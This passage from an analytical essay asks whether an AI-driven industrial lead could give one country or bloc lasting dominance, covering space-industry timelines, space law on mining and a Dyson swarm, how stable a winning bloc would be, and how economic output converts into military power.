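Nothing like this industry exists today. In January 2026, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review listed a crewed Moon landing in 2027 or 2028 among NASA's plans. EJIL: Talk!'s *What on Earth is Happening to Space Law?* cited a view that robotic mining on the Moon or nearby asteroids was at least 20 to 25 years away. A critic of the Dyson swarm essay likened the gap between today's space industry and a self-copying factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a battery gigafactory. Radiation would damage the equipment, and sending power or data between planets would be difficult.

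Solar power beamed from orbit may also be too expensive to become a major source of energy on Earth, according to GESDA's *Extraterrestrial resources*. This wouldn't matter much if factories and computers in space used the power where panels collected it.

These forecasts mostly assume that people do the engineering. AI and robots able to double an economy every year could greatly shorten the timelines, but a country would need those machines before the race began. Davidson's argument therefore has a timing problem, because a leader that waited until growth on Earth stopped might lose its majority within a few years, while even a fast Dyson swarm takes decades in the essay's estimate. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to start expanding into space well before then.

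Davidson himself doubts that space is necessary. In a comment on the essay, he guessed that Earth has enough room for growth to let one country gain a decisive strategic advantage before expanding into space. If so, that country could use its advantage to prevent others from catching up, but it would probably need more than economic growth to do so.

### What the law allows

The main law on space is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. It leaves every state free to use space but forbids any of them to appropriate it "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Governments must authorise and supervise their companies' activities there, so a country can't avoid the treaty by leaving the work to private firms.

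The treaty doesn't specifically address minerals that have already been extracted. A 2015 US law gives companies property rights in resources they collect, and Luxembourg followed in 2017. Mak's *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements* describes a newer group of national laws, including Italy's from June 2025. Su's *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space* (2022) argues that the ban on appropriation doesn't extend to extracting resources, but ESIL's *Space Mining in Practice* reports that states and experts still disagree sharply about whether space mining is legal.

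The law on collecting sunlight is even less settled. *3 stages of competition* states that taking control of the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm would be completely legal today, and notes that nobody objected when NASA's Parker Solar Probe used solar power near the Sun. But one probe is a poor precedent for a swarm that would leave little sunlight for anyone else. Other countries could argue that such a swarm amounts to appropriation by use. They could also cite the treaty's requirements to show "due regard" for their interests and to consult them before any activity likely to cause harmful interference.

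The Outer Space Treaty would be hard to enforce. It created no court or police force, as Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) points out, and a country can leave it on one year's notice. The Artemis Accords, an American-led agreement with 70 signatories, add practical rules for lunar missions but aren't legally binding.

A United Nations working group is drafting principles on space resources and hopes to reach consensus by 2027, its chair told the *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The principles will also be non-binding, though Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, thinks they may become the foundations of international law on the subject.

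Countries could gain lasting control without claiming territory. The Open Lunar Foundation's *Regulation Without Appropriation* describes how the first operator at a lunar crater could set up a "temporary" working zone around the best ice and still be there 50 years later. *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that some researchers want a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon because they are concerned about damage to the lunar environment. A moratorium would also give countries more time to agree on how to divide the Moon's resources.

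### Would a winning bloc turn on itself?

A bloc that outgrew the world would also have to stay united afterward. In Davidson's example of 100 equal parties, people might refuse to join a bloc of 51 because 26 of its members could later exclude the rest.

They could also form a larger bloc. Two equal parties are safe from each other because neither has a majority, but in a group of three, two can exclude the third. A group of four is safe again. Excluding one member would take the other three, but those three would then be unsafe, so whichever of them expected to be excluded next should refuse. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are safe, while the sizes in between are not. A bloc of 51 would shrink to 32, so 19 of its members should not have joined, but a bloc of 64 could exclude the other 36 and then stay together.

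This result holds only if the members are equal and all reason perfectly, and countries are far from equal. The United States produces about 59% of the G7's output at market exchange rates and 52% at purchasing power parity. If the G7 outgrew everyone else, the United States could then drop the other six without a partner. To keep the American share of a bloc below half at market exchange rates, American allies would need the bloc, including the United States, to produce more than 52% of world output.

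Davidson offers four reasons why a bloc might form anyway:

- **Risk-taking.** Some people join coups even though a successful coup makes the next one more likely. In the example, a member of the 51 who thought the final 32 would be chosen at random would have a 63% chance of ending up with about 3% of output. On average that is about 2%, double what each party has now. A gambler might accept those odds, but a government risking permanent irrelevance probably wouldn't.
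- **Shared ideology.** Democracies might unite against authoritarian countries and trust that no smaller group of them would find an equally strong reason to split off. The communist bloc is a counterexample, since the Soviet Union withdrew its technical experts from China in 1960 and the two countries became rivals. Democracies may be more reliable partners, but they can also elect governments that see their allies as rivals.
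- **Credible commitments.** Members might use AI to bind themselves never to split. They would need systems that kept enforcing the agreement after a powerful member changed its mind, and nobody has shown how to build these. A simpler method would be to leave each member in charge of something the others need, such as chips or lithography machines. This would work only until one member learned to make everything itself.
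- **Government power.** A single country doesn't have this problem in the same form, because its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. But that helps only a country that can outgrow the world without allies, and it leaves open whether a small group could take control of the government and exclude everyone else from inside.

### From output to military power

A larger economy can make more weapons. Binder notes that war planners funded early work on input-output tables to learn how quickly industry could switch to making arms. An automated economy wouldn't need people to build weapons and would need fewer soldiers to use them, so a small country could have more firepower than a much more populous one. The fourfold lead in output from a two-year head start would extend to weapons of all kinds, from artillery shells to drones.

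A country's industrial strength can matter more than whether it invented a weapon. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from taking full advantage of military electrification, according to *Engines of power*. Britain, which had a stronger industry, became a leader in the field. This is some evidence that a country with the second-best AI and the largest manufacturing base could end up stronger than the AI leader.

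Size might also bring better weapons. In the January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The figure fits recent rates of economic growth. If output doubles about every 30 years, a country with twice its rival's output may be where the rival will be in 30 years.

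The conversion works only if better technology caused the growth. Binder's economy doubles every year just by building more of the same machines, so a country with an economy twice as large would have twice as many weapons of the same kind.

Kokotajlo measures military leads in time instead of GDP, so a six-month lead would equal about 50 years of progress at the earlier pace if AI made progress 100 times faster. This is a better measure than economic size, but it assumes that weapons, which have to be built and tested, improve as fast as the underlying research.

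Nuclear weapons also make conventional superiority less useful. North Korea produces far less than 0.1% of world output, yet its nuclear weapons make attacking it very dangerous. Even a country with 90% of world output couldn't simply give orders to nuclear-armed rivals unless it could reliably destroy or intercept their missiles. It could probably afford to work on such systems, but its rivals would have reason to act before it finished.

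### Who controls the output?

In a market economy, most output belongs to companies and households that want different things. Suppose the leading country produces 60% of world output and spends 3% of it on its armed forces, while the other countries spend 5% of theirs. The leader would be economically dominant, but the other countries together would spend more on their armed forces, 2% of world output against the leader's 1.8%. Some of the leader's companies would probably also be selling equipment to those countries.

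Governments can take much more in an emergency. The United States spent nearly 40% of its GDP on the military at the height of the Second World War. Voters supported that spending because they believed the war was necessary, but they might not support similar spending to keep other countries poor. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian governments might have a large enough structural advantage in an industrial explosion to become the dominant industrial power even if they lose the race to AGI. A government that already directs most investment can turn growth into weapons without first persuading thousands of owners.

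Automation could weaken this constraint on democracies too. Binder thinks governments have stayed accountable partly because they have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Rulers with oil wells can already ignore their citizens, and he warns that full automation could put every state in that position. But oil-state governments usually own or control the oil. If private companies owned the machines, governments would depend on them for revenue and perhaps for weapons, much as the United States relies on private rockets for access to space. The Bennett School compares today's space companies to the chartered companies of the colonial era. One of these, the East India Company, ruled much of India with its own army for decades before the British government took over.
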